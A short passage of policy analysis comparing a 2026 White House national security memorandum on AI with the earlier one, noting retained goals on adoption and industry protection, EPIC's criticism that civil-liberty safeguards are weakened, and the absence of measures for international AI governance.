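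The new memorandum therefore keeps much of the first two aims, including faster adoption and protection for American AI companies. The two administrations disagree more about safeguards. The White House says civil liberties are "non-negotiable," but the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new text only "pays lip service" to them. The memorandum appears to keep least of the third aim. The White House's summary lists no measure to help other countries adopt or govern AI.
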